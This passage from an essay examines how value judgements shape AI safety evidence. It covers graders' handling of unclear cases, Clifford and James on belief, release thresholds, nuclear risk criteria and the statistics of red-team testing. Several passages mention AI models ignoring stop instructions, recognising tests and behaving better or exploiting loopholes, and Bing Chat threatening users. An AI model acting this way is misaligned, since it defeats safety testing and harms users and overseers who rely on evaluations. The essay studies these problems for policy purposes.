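She should first rerun the 6 tasks with a better log, which would probably cost far less than another two-year rat study. If the new runs don't settle it, she can report 8 clear failures and 6 unclear cases, and explain why those 6 are unclear. Jeffrey's advice works well here, because the developer can see that the decision depends on the unclear cases and take responsibility for how to treat them. If there had been only 2 clear failures and 3 unclear cases, the model would have passed however the unclear cases were counted, and nobody would have needed to consider the consequences of error.

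Rudner's argument still holds if the developer requires a single number or a simple pass or fail, and gives no instructions about unclear cases. The evaluator then has to decide how to count them, and her decision determines whether the model goes on sale. She could count each case according to what most probably happened, but if she can't estimate that, she has little basis for deciding except which mistake would be worse. The developer could make the choice for her by adding an instruction such as "count unclear cases as failures" to its rule. That would still be a value judgement, but the developer has more authority to make it.

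Douglas's argument still applies to cases that the evaluator doesn't think of as unclear. Across 1,000 transcripts, she will make dozens of quick decisions that she never records. A slight tendency to give the model the benefit of the doubt might remove 3 or 4 failures from the total, and no reader of her report could tell. If she is comparing two models, the tendency may cancel out. Douglas makes this point about pathologists who don't know which rats received dioxin. Their leaning should affect all the groups equally if borderline slides are spread evenly among them. In the dioxin study, however, most of the borderline slides came from rats given higher doses, which also visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them.

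An evaluator could have the same trouble with versions A and B. Suppose A has 20 clear failures and no unclear cases, while B has 5 clear failures and 10 unclear cases because its training also made its replies vaguer. If the evaluator counts the unclear cases as passes, B has 15 fewer failures than A, and the break-even rate is 0.4 points of capability per failure avoided. If she counts them as failures, B has only 5 fewer, and the rate rises to 1.2. The warehouse would give up 0.6 points per failure avoided, so it should buy B on the first count and A on the second. Hiding the models' names from the evaluator would help only a little, because she would soon recognise B by its vagueness.

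Often no person reads the transcripts. In most of the safety tax experiments, another language model classified answers as harmful or harmless, and the researchers may never have judged any particular case. Magnus (2022), in *The scope of inductive risk*, considers scientists who similarly rely on conventions, sealed instruments or opaque algorithms. He argues that value judgements can still affect their conclusions, but that the values may belong to institutions or to people who made the relevant choices long ago. If a programmer instructed the grading model to mark any doubtful answer as harmful, that instruction affects every later result, including results for uses the programmer never imagined.

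Researchers can measure a grading model's bias and correct for it. Suppose the model marks 30 of 1,000 answers as failures, and a check by human readers shows that it misses 20% of real failures and wrongly marks 1% of acceptable answers. The true number of failures is then about 25. This correction requires no opinion about which kind of mistake is worse. But the human readers will also have met unclear answers and been told how to mark them, and those instructions may reflect such an opinion.

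## How much evidence to demand before believing or acting

An evaluator who judges unclear cases at least examines them, but people can also become certain that something is safe by deliberately not examining the evidence. The classic discussion of whether this is wrong uses the example of a ship.

### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship was not very well built and has often needed repairs. The owner worries that he ought to pay for an overhaul. Then he reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms, decides to trust in Providence, and stops suspecting the builders. He sincerely believes the ship is sound when it sails, but it sinks and he collects the insurance.

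Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity was no excuse, because he had "no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely and made many more voyages, and merely lucky that nobody found out.

An executive at an AI company could convince herself in the same way. Her engineers report that a new model sometimes keeps running after a stop instruction, and say they need two months to find out why. She recalls that the last three models caused no trouble, tells herself that engineers always worry, and becomes convinced that this one is safe. On Clifford's view, she has already done wrong, even if the release causes no harm. A company's record of releases without accidents therefore doesn't show that it made its release decisions well.

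The executive might reply that her beliefs are her own business, provided she runs the tests. Clifford considered this reply and agreed that people have a duty to investigate however certain they feel. But he thought the belief itself did damage, because someone who is already convinced can't investigate as fairly as someone in doubt. She might order the tests and then interpret every ambiguous log in the model's favour.

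Clifford concluded that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He applied this even to trivial beliefs, because he thought credulity is a habit and spreads from person to person. He supported this empirical claim with comparisons to theft and plague rather than with observations. His rule is much easier to accept for beliefs about whether a ship is safe to sail than for beliefs about gossip.

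But he also wrote that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief, because acting and watching the results is how they get better evidence. An executive who followed this advice could release a model to a few offices while doubting that it was safe, as long as she watched what it did there.

### James on the risk of waiting

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), objected that Clifford had noticed only one of two duties. People should avoid believing what is false, but they should also try to believe what is true. These aims can conflict, since someone who believes nothing avoids every mistake but also misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

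James thought people may let their hopes and fears decide a choice only when evidence cannot settle it and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both answers seem possible to the person choosing, and forced if she can't avoid choosing. It is momentous if a lot depends on it and she may not get another chance or can't reverse the decision later. Leaving the question open would also be a decision, and it also risks missing the truth.

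According to Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a choice between doing something now and not doing it now is always forced, because declining to choose means not doing it. Whether to release a model this month is such a choice. William James's argument therefore counts against a regulator who thinks that withholding a model until the evidence is complete is neutral, because if the model is safe, its users lose its benefits every week it is withheld.

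James gives less help to the executive who already believes her model is safe. He allowed people to believe without enough evidence only when evidence can't settle the question, and her engineers have told her how to settle this one. He thought people can almost always wait before making up their minds on scientific questions. He also defended a right to believe "at our own risk", but most of the risk from her model falls on other people.

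Some of his best examples are cases where believing something helps to make it true. A few robbers can rob a whole train because each passenger expects to fight alone. If the passengers all trusted one another to resist, nobody would try to rob them. Trust might work like this between AI companies, if each will keep a promise to slow down only when it expects the others to keep theirs. But being confident in a ship or an AI model doesn't make the ship's hull stronger or the model more likely to follow instructions.

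The executive could also follow Jeffrey's advice and base the decision on the probability that the model is safe, without first settling whether to believe that it is. James would have resisted separating belief from action so sharply, since he measured belief by willingness to act. Philosophers have since argued about how closely the two are connected.

### Whether high stakes change what people know

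Clifford's successors, called evidentialists, hold that only evidence bears on what people should believe, but few are as strict as he was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* describes a moderate version under which a health official judging a drug trial needs strong evidence, but people may believe on weaker evidence that there is still milk in the fridge.

In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Fantl and McGrath (2002) define evidentialism as the view that if two people have the same evidence for and against a claim, either both are justified in believing it or neither is. By "justified" they mean having good enough evidence to know.

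They test this definition with two cases. In the first, you are on a station platform in Boston, on your way to a relaxing holiday. A man tells you that, according to the ticket office, the train coming in makes all the little stops, including Foxboro. You are going further down the line and hardly care, so you believe him. In the second, your career depends on getting to Foxboro as soon as possible, and you overhear the same remark. It seems you should check. You have the same evidence in both cases, but many people would say that you know where the train stops only in the first. If they are right, evidentialism is false. The view that practical stakes can affect whether you know something is called pragmatic encroachment.

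Evidentialists have an answer. The philosopher Richard Foley separates rational belief, which aims only at accuracy, from responsible belief, which also takes account of a person's other goals. Both travellers' beliefs are equally rational, but it would be irresponsible of the one whose career is at stake to stop inquiring. Fantl and McGrath accept that the train cases alone can't refute this answer, so they add an argument about action. Applied to the executive, it runs:

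1. She knows that the model is safe.
2. She knows that if it is safe, releasing it is the best thing to do.
3. So she knows that releasing it is the best thing to do.
4. So it is rational for her to release it.

At a 4% chance that the model is unsafe, the release formula favours withholding it if a false clearance would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm (*H* = 99*D*), so line 4 is false. Line 2 is true, because a safe model does more good on sale than on a shelf. Fantl and McGrath would conclude that line 1 is false and she doesn't know that the model is safe, however sure she feels. If the model will only format spreadsheets and *H* is 9*D*, releasing it is rational at the same 4%, and the argument gives no reason to deny that she knows. (This assumes that being 96% sure can ever amount to knowledge, which is doubtful. Someone with a lottery ticket can be far surer than that of losing,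 and still doesn't seem to know it.)

Fantl and McGrath admit in *Pragmatic Encroachment* that this has awkward results. A tester who has run 100,000 trials for a chemical plant might not know that a model is safe, while an office manager who has run 1,000 trials does know, simply because less depends on his being right.

The philosopher Jason Stanley goes further and holds that high stakes can change a person's evidence and probabilities as well as her knowledge. Fantl and McGrath reply that being offered a large bet on a die landing on six doesn't change the chance of a six. Their reply is convincing, and it also applies to the executive's 4%, since *H* already accounts for how bad an accident would be.

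Other philosophers accept the intuition about the trains but deny that stakes affect knowledge. Keith DeRose thinks the standard for using the word "know" is higher when more is at stake, so the same person can truthfully claim to know something in one conversation and deny knowing it in another. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, examines the possibility that a person in a high-stakes case still knows, but that something defeats her reason to act on what she knows.

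None of these theories supports the executive releasing the model when *H* is 99*D*. They differ on how to describe her state of mind, and therefore on what she may tell other people. If she says "we know it's safe" with office customers in mind, the managers of a chemical plant may assume she has met a much higher standard than she has. She can avoid misleading them by giving them her figure of 4% and the tests it is based on.

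### Believing a claim and accepting it

People can't simply decide to feel less confident. The philosopher L. J. Cohen held that belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty. He contrasted it with acceptance, the voluntary, all-or-nothing act of taking a claim as settled for some purpose. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, added that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another.

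This describes the executive's position. She may be unable to stop believing that the model is safe, but she can choose when to rely on that belief. She could reasonably take the model's safety as settled when she books launch advertising, which she can cancel, but not when she decides whether to sell the model to a chemical plant. A company could make it a rule that nobody's confidence, however sincere, counts as a reason to release a model until outsiders have tested it.

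The distinction also means that evidentialists and their opponents could agree that evidence alone determines how confident the executive should be, while the stakes determine what she may take for granted when she acts. Clifford's worry about biased investigators would remain, and it is a good reason to have someone else design the tests.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make the same kind of decision for millions of people, usually with less information than the company has. They risk either acting too early or waiting too long, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

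Every new technology creates some version of this dilemma, but AI makes it worse because the systems change faster than researchers can study them. When Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, the limit had been under 10 minutes. A careful two-year study of how such agents fail would describe systems that most people had stopped using by the time the study came out.

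Waiting may not produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Acting early could run into the same problem. If a government made one test compulsory and models then learned to recognise it, companies would have to keep paying for results that no longer meant much.

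### Tobacco, fossil fuels and slanted evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that calls for more evidence have often delayed regulation that was already overdue. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these remarks beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI safety bill, saying current evidence didn't justify it, and invite readers to guess which is which. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill and said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

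The resemblance is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong, since a statement that is false about tobacco can be true about something else. Casper and colleagues chose precedents in which the danger turned out to be real. To find out how often a demand for more evidence is a mistake, someone would also have to count the scares that proved unfounded.

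In *Smokescreen*, the journalist Laura Hiscott (2025) acknowledges another limit to the comparison. Tobacco companies hid the dangers of their product, whereas some leaders of AI companies talk publicly about the dangers of theirs. She mentions a cynical explanation, that these leaders want regulators to think only their companies can solve the problem.

Casper and colleagues' better argument is that the existing evidence is slanted. They give six reasons, the first of which is that companies control what they disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Another reason is that researchers study what is easy to measure. They can easily count a model's openly prejudiced statements, and developers can train it to stop making them, but the model may still associate some groups with worse things in ways that are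 much harder to detect.

A good record can also hide a danger that hasn't yet appeared. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke up on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would get through nine flights about 39% of the time.

Their other reasons concern the researchers. Most come from a few countries and may overlook problems such as caste prejudice in India. Their field prizes performance, and Hiscott reports that only 2% of 100 prominent AI papers in one analysis mentioned any potential harm. The research also gets much of its funding from companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues complain that a 2024 call for evidence-based policy by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors failed to disclose that five of them had ties to for-profit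 companies. A note later added to the article acknowledges that several authors had unlisted affiliations but does not identify those affiliations.

Most of these biases would make AI look safer than it is. Some could exaggerate the danger, since a laboratory test can put a model in situations that users rarely create. Either way, a government that responds only to the evidence it already has is responding partly to other people's choices about what to study and publish.

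### Rules that restrict and rules that inform

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules that produce information sooner.

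They propose 15 measures, all meant to produce evidence without assuming which risks are real:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers of the most advanced systems would register them and document their intended uses, their own risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security measures, use of computing power, and any procedures for shutting the systems down.
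- Governments would receive these documents in full and the public would receive edited versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.
- Developers would label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

By their count, by February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United Kingdom and the United States one each. Nobody had given courts the power to compare documents.

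They have a good reason for wanting these duties to be compulsory. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a fault can lose the company a lawsuit years later. A company that investigates its own product carefully may therefore do worse in court than one that avoids finding out. Clifford's shipowner similarly dismissed his doubts about his ship instead of having it overhauled. If every developer has to keep records, and courts can see whose records are thin, a developer no longer gains an advantage by failing to investigate.

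Casper and colleagues expect some people to object that the measures would be too burdensome, and reply that leading developers have already promised to take the most demanding ones. They also expect the objection that the information would lead to stricter rules, and argue that it could do so only by persuading people, which is the purpose of evidence.

Both replies are reasonable, though gathering information can be less neutral than they suggest. Requiring an independent assessment restricts a developer that has to wait three months for the assessors. Officials must also decide which incidents are serious enough to report. And asking whether a developer can shut its system down, rather than whether users like it, reflects a judgement about what matters. Hardly anyone would dispute that judgement, which helps explain why people who disagree about bans may still agree on reporting.

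### The victims of caution

Rules that restrict AI are different, because they can also harm people. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI already helps with healthcare, scientific research and education. Suppose a medical model has a 96% chance of being safe and preventing 300 deaths a year, and a 4% chance of being unsafe and causing 2,700 a year through bad advice. Releasing it would cause an expected 108 deaths a year (4% of 2,700), while withholding it would fail to prevent an expected 288 (96% of 300). A regulator who withholds it out of caution should therefore expect 180 more deaths a year than one who releases it.

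A patient whose doctor misses a tumour will probably never learn that an unreleased model could have caught it, whereas the victims of a bad model would be easier to identify and could sue. A regulator who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be more cautious than a comparison of deaths from delay and from release would justify. William James asked what proof there was that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear", and a regulator who holds back a model owes an answer to the patients it could have helped.

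Sometimes there is a good reason to demand strong evidence of safety before releasing a model. If an unsafe version of the model would cause 29,700 deaths instead of 2,700, releasing it would cause an expected 1,188 deaths, and the regulator should withhold it. Reversibility can also matter, because a government can end a delay when better evidence arrives, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. However, ending a delay does not help the people who died during it.

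When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. One law might require developers to show that a model is at least 95% likely to be safe before they release it. Another might require the government to show that a model is at least 95% likely to be unsafe before banning it. Both demand equally strong evidence, but they treat every model between those thresholds differently. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being unsafe could be released only under the second law.

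The release formula shows what each law assumes about the relative sizes of *H* and *D*. Withholding a model as soon as the chance of danger exceeds 5% makes sense if *H* is 19 times *D*. Waiting until that chance reaches 95% makes sense if *D* is 19 times *H*, which means that keeping a safe model from its users is far worse than releasing an unsafe one. That might be true of a model that recommends films. A legislator who calls for strong evidence before any restriction on a model that runs machinery is taking a very unusual view of how bad accidents are, though she may think she is only being rigorous.

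### What a further test is worth

Running another test doesn't avoid the value judgement, because whether to inquire further depends partly on how important it is to be right. Fantl and McGrath call this obvious, and even a strict evidentialist can agree. A traveller with an important appointment should check at the ticket office, but one on holiday needn't bother.

We can use the release formula to calculate how much a test is worth. In the earlier example, a model had a 4% chance of being unsafe. With a perfect test, people would release the model if it was safe and withhold it if it wasn't, so their expected loss would be zero. The test is therefore worth the loss they would expect without it.

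Without a test, someone who thinks *H* is 99*D* should withhold the model. She then has a 96% chance of losing *D* by keeping a safe model off the market, so her expected loss is 0.96*D* and the test is worth up to that much to her. Someone who thinks *H* is 9*D* should release the model if there is no test. He then has a 4% chance of losing 9*D*, so his expected loss is 0.36*D* and the test is worth up to that much to him. If the money and months of delay needed for the test add up to 0.5*D*, she should run it and he should release the model without it. They disagree about whether to gather more evidence even though they agree about the model and the test.

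Real tests make mistakes, so the table also includes two imperfect tests, each of which clears 90% of safe models. The good test wrongly clears 5% of unsafe models, while the weak one wrongly clears 60%, perhaps because many unsafe models detect that they are being tested and behave well.

| Test | Worth if *H* = 9*D* | Worth if *H* = 99*D* |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.36*D* | 0.96*D* |
| Good | 0.25*D* | 0.67*D* |
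| Weak | 0.05*D* | Nothing |

The weak test is useless to the more cautious person because its result can't change her decision. Out of every 1,000 models like this one, 960 are safe and 40 are unsafe. The test clears 864 of the safe ones and 24 of the unsafe ones, so a model that passes still has a 2.7% chance of being unsafe. Her limit is 1%, so she would withhold the model whether it passed or failed. The other person's limit is 10%, so he would release a model that passed and withhold one that failed, since 16 of the 112 that fail, or about 14%, are unsafe. Greater caution can therefore lead someone to want better tests rather than more of them.

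The disagreement also depends on how likely the danger is. If the chance that the model is unsafe were 20%, both people would withhold it without a test. A perfect test could then help them only by letting them release a safe model they would otherwise have withheld, and it would be worth 0.8*D* to each of them.

A developer may want fewer tests than the public does even if nobody is hiding anything. Suppose the public would lose 99*D* from the release of an unsafe model, but the developer would bear only 9*D* of that in lawsuits and lost sales. Suppose also that each would lose *D* if a safe model were withheld. At a 4% chance of danger, a perfect test is worth 0.96*D* to the public but only 0.36*D* to the developer, so the developer will refuse to pay 0.5*D* for it. This is a better argument for compulsory testing than the tobacco industry's history of hiding evidence, because it applies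 to honest companies too.

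## Where a well-defined safety criterion lets evidence decide

A government that requires testing must also define a passing result. Suppose it lets a model run industrial machinery only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that the model ignores fewer than 10 stop instructions per 1,000. A model counts as ignoring an instruction if it is still running five seconds later. Testers must draw the tasks at random from the records of working factories.

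The rule fixes what counts as a failure, the maximum failure rate, the conditions of use and the evidential standard. Choosing these took value judgements, but whether a particular model passes is now an empirical question. Version A fails because it ignored 20 of 1,000 instructions. Version B ignored only 5, but it also fails, because a model with a true failure rate of 10 per 1,000 would ignore 5 or fewer about 7% of the time, and the rule allows at most 5%. If the developer runs 10,000 tests and B ignores 50 instructions, B passes, because the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 6.3 per 1,000, below the limit of 10.

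The office manager, whose exchange rate is 0.1, may think this rule is absurdly strict, while people living beside the chemical plant, with a rate of 5, may think it is far too lax. Both must still agree that B failed after 1,000 tests and passed after 10,000. The argument that values come first shows that a decision needs a value premise, but here the rule supplies it, so nobody has a reason to consult their values again while counting failures.

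Either of them can accept the verdict and still object to the developer selling B if they reject the rule.

### Limits for nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has used numerical criteria like this for years. Its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014, revised 2020) sets an upper and a lower figure for most risks, with radiation doses given in millisieverts (mSv).

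| Risk, per year | Upper figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dose to an employee who works with radiation | 20 mSv (legal limit) | 1 mSv |
| Dose to anyone outside the site | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
| Chance that accidents at the site kill a particular person outside it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance of accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

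New sites should meet the upper figures. Inspectors stop pressing for improvements at sites below the lower figures, because ONR thinks its staff could do more good elsewhere.

The dose limits show how evidence can settle a question once there is a criterion. Suppose an employee's records show a dose of 23 mSv for the year. An inspector who wants more nuclear power stations and a campaigner who wants to close them all must both conclude that the dose exceeded the legal limit.

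They might still argue about where the limit came from. On the estimate ONR uses, 20 mSv a year gives a worker about an 8 in 10,000 annual chance of dying from it. That is slightly below the most that British regulators think a person should normally bear from all sources, which is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. Radiation studies can estimate how many people a dose will kill, but they can't show that workers may reasonably bear ten times as much risk as the public.

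The figure for accidents that kill 100 or more people involves another judgement. ONR counts deaths over 100 years and only among the population of the United Kingdom. An accident that killed 60 people in Britain and 60 in France would therefore fall below the threshold. Two analysts who follow these rules should get similar answers, but a French citizen might reasonably object to excluding deaths in France.

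Evidence has also changed some of the figures. Average doses in the British nuclear industry fell by more than two-thirds between 1992 and 2004, and in 2006 regulators lowered several of the lower figures to match. Estimates of how dangerous radiation is had hardly changed, but the industry had shown it could achieve lower doses. This fits Dewey's view that people revise their ends as they learn what reaching them involves.

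Apart from the legal limits on dose, ONR's figures are targets that don't settle a decision by themselves. ONR tells inspectors to use them as "approximate guidelines". Inspectors should be wary of a company that refines its calculation until the answer drops just below a target, because a small change in an estimate does not make an unsafe site safe. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft for consultation, keeps the main accident figures but renames them "risk indicators" and states that the framework has no legal status. An old site that exceeds an upper figure may keep running if its operator can't reasonably reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to do so later.

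This caution makes sense because employers can monitor a worker's dose, but nobody can watch a power station for long enough to learn whether it has a major accident once in 100,000 years.

### What a run of clean tests shows

The difficulty of measuring rare failures follows from simple arithmetic. If a system fails at a rate *p* and each test is independent of the others, the chance that it gets through *n* tests without a failure is

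(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that fails 1 test in 100 on average has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, and a system with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. Passing 300 in a row is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. More generally, after *n* tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, which for small *p* gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

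By this rule, showing directly that a site has a major accident less than once in 100,000 years would take about 300,000 years of accident-free operation. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual components. If a cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, both fail together about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can test pumps often enough to estimate both rates. But this calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and a flood could disable both pumps at once.

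In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the security researcher Bandana Kaur (2026) applies similar arithmetic to red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI model misbehave before its users do. Kaur asks how much a clean result should persuade someone that a model causes harm at half the suspected rate rather than at the full rate. Kaur says halving harm is the improvement that safety reports claim most often.

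Suppose the suspected rate is 1 in 100. A model with that rate has about a 25% chance of passing all 138 tests, while a model with half the rate has about a 50% chance. The safer model is twice as likely to pass them all, so a pass on every test doubles the odds that the model is the safer one. Someone who began at even odds should now put them at two to one.

As harm gets rarer, the number of tests grows in inverse proportion:

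| Suspected harm rate | Clean tests that double the odds of half that rate | Clean tests that put the 95% upper bound at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,400 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 14,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1.4 million | About 3 million |

Multiplying the odds that a model is safe by ten, rather than just doubling them, takes 457 clean tests if the suspected failure rate is 1 in 100. A regulator who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs 914 clean tests at that rate, or about 92,000 if the suspected rate is 1 in 10,000.

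Kaur compared these numbers with eight widely used sets of test prompts. Six of them have enough prompts for a clean result to put the rate below about 1 in 100. The largest has 2,100, so even a clean result would leave open a rate of 1 in 1,000. Public tests can therefore provide good evidence about common kinds of harm but very little about rare catastrophes. If no one can run more than 100,000 tests, a clean result can't double the odds once the suspected rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000.

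A single failure can also mean less than people expect. In 520 tests, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 should fail about five times, and a model with half that rate between two and three times. A single failure therefore favours the lower rate by nearly seven to one. But if the suspected rate is 1 in 1,000 and the alternative is half that, a single failure raises the odds of the higher rate by about half. Readers can't tell whether a model did well or badly from a journalist's report that testers "found a failure".

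Kaur writes that people can calculate what an evaluation can prove, rather than relying on judgement alone. That is right once somebody has chosen the suspected harm rate, the size of improvement that matters, the change in odds that counts as enough and the number of tests anyone can afford. Some of those choices depend on how bad each mistake would be. After the choices are made, a regulator can calculate, before paying for a proposed test, whether it could ever meet the standard.

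Skilled testers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. If a team's attacks succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, then failing to break a model raises the odds that it is acceptable ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at a suspected rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team's attacks succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failure to break one would provide no evidence. To learn which sort of team they have, developers must test it on a model they already know is dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models and almost never publish the results.

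### Repeated tests and unfamiliar conditions

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Testers often break this assumption by writing a few prompts and varying the wording. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too.

Suppose 1,000 stop instructions consist of 40 tasks with 25 variants each, and results within a task have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, so the 1,000 tests provide only as much information as about 294 independent ones. If the model obeys every instruction, the upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 10.1 per 1,000, rather than the 3 per 1,000 that fully independent tests would give. A model that never failed would narrowly miss the government's limit. Kaur acknowledges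 that the correction is approximate, but it is much more accurate than treating all 1,000 tests as independent.

Skilled attacks raise the same issue. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has made one independent attempt, not 100. For a second, somebody else has to start from the beginning.

Anyone setting a criterion must also decide what to count. In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but as Kaur points out, it did not report how many of them were harmful. Someone could use these figures to check whether Claude 2 gave a harmful response to more than 1 in 100 prompts, but not whether more than 1 in 100 of its responses were harmful.

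A harder problem is that tests may not resemble real use. Suppose a model always obeys the word "stop" and always ignores "hold", which factory workers use for 1 in 50 of their instructions. If testers only ever say "stop", the model will pass 10,000 tests without a failure, and running more of these tests will only make people more confident in the wrong failure rate. In the factory, the model will ignore 20 instructions per 1,000, the same as version A.

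Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots, to see how closely the tests resemble real use. On a measure of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real questions. Some difference is to be expected, because the tests are supposed to resemble attacks, and most people who use chatbots aren't attacking them. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the tests with, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing tests.

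The government's rule deals with this by requiring tasks from the records of working factories, where the word "hold" would turn up. Outsiders can check whether the testers really sampled those records at random. The requirement helps less if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. In that case, the criterion is still clear, but the tests can't determine whether the model meets it. The verdict then depends on who has the burden of proof, which this rule puts on the developer.

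### Thresholds for AI

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold applies to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as help a novice make a weapon. A risk threshold depends on how likely and how severe a harm would be, like ONR's figures for accidents.

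Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which don't require them to estimate how often terrorists will attempt an attack. Nobody knows how to estimate that reliably. But Raman and colleagues call capability an "(imperfect) proxy for risk". Two models might have the same capability, each raising a novice's chance of making a dangerous substance from 1% to 2%. If one is available only to 1,000 laboratory workers whose identities the developer has checked, and anyone can download the other, the second is much more dangerous. Conversely, a model that teaches people how to build a weapon may do little harm if nobody can get the materials.

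A capability threshold still depends on a view about how much risk is acceptable, though readers may not notice. If a company's rules apply only to models that match a human expert on biological weapons, the company has in effect decided to tolerate models that know slightly less. Raman and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of safety by setting the threshold perhaps halfway to expert level, particularly for models that people can download. They say much less about why halfway is the right distance.

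The best test Raman and colleagues offer for a threshold is whether several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Some of their own proposals don't yet pass it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they suggest a threshold at which a model is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and scientific papers. They define "substantial" as more than detectable, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement, although they propose expert ratings and statistical tests to make it more exact. Their misinformation example uses an increase of "x%" in reach and a "y%" threshold for engagement. Evidence can't show whether a model has crossed these thresholds until somebody replaces *x* and *y* with numbers. Raman and colleagues explain that they are offering a template and not drawing the red lines themselves.

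A numerical threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success rate by 8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 14, and the threshold is 10. The model passes if the rule uses the 8-point estimate and fails if it uses the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues describe both options and recommend a larger trial when the interval includes the threshold.

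For general-purpose AI, the conditions of use may be the hardest part of a criterion to specify. A nuclear power station has one main job, but the same AI model might be used to draft letters and to adjust drug pumps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of managing risks from the most advanced models. Under established standards, an organisation states what its system is for and how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risks. But most AI standards were written for narrower systems. What an advanced model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect it to, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

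Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that persist because scientists disagree from those that arise because new AI practices conflict with established risk management, or because organisations don't do what everyone agrees they should. A well-defined criterion helps most when an organisation doesn't follow agreed practice, because outsiders can see that it has breached a stated limit. It helps less when scientists don't yet know how to measure the failure. For example, writing "no more than 1 in a million" into law wouldn't give anyone a way to measure a failure rate that low.

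A regulator could deal with the variety of uses by writing a separate criterion for each important one, as with the rule for industrial machinery. This would make the tests more informative, but the regulator would have to settle many more limits, and developers often could not predict which would matter for a new model.

### Two companies and their own rules

Most of the rules now governing advanced AI models come from the companies that build them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's own alignment standards. Astra was more capable than its predecessors, so OpenAI gave up some capability, and presumably some revenue, because of the model's test results.

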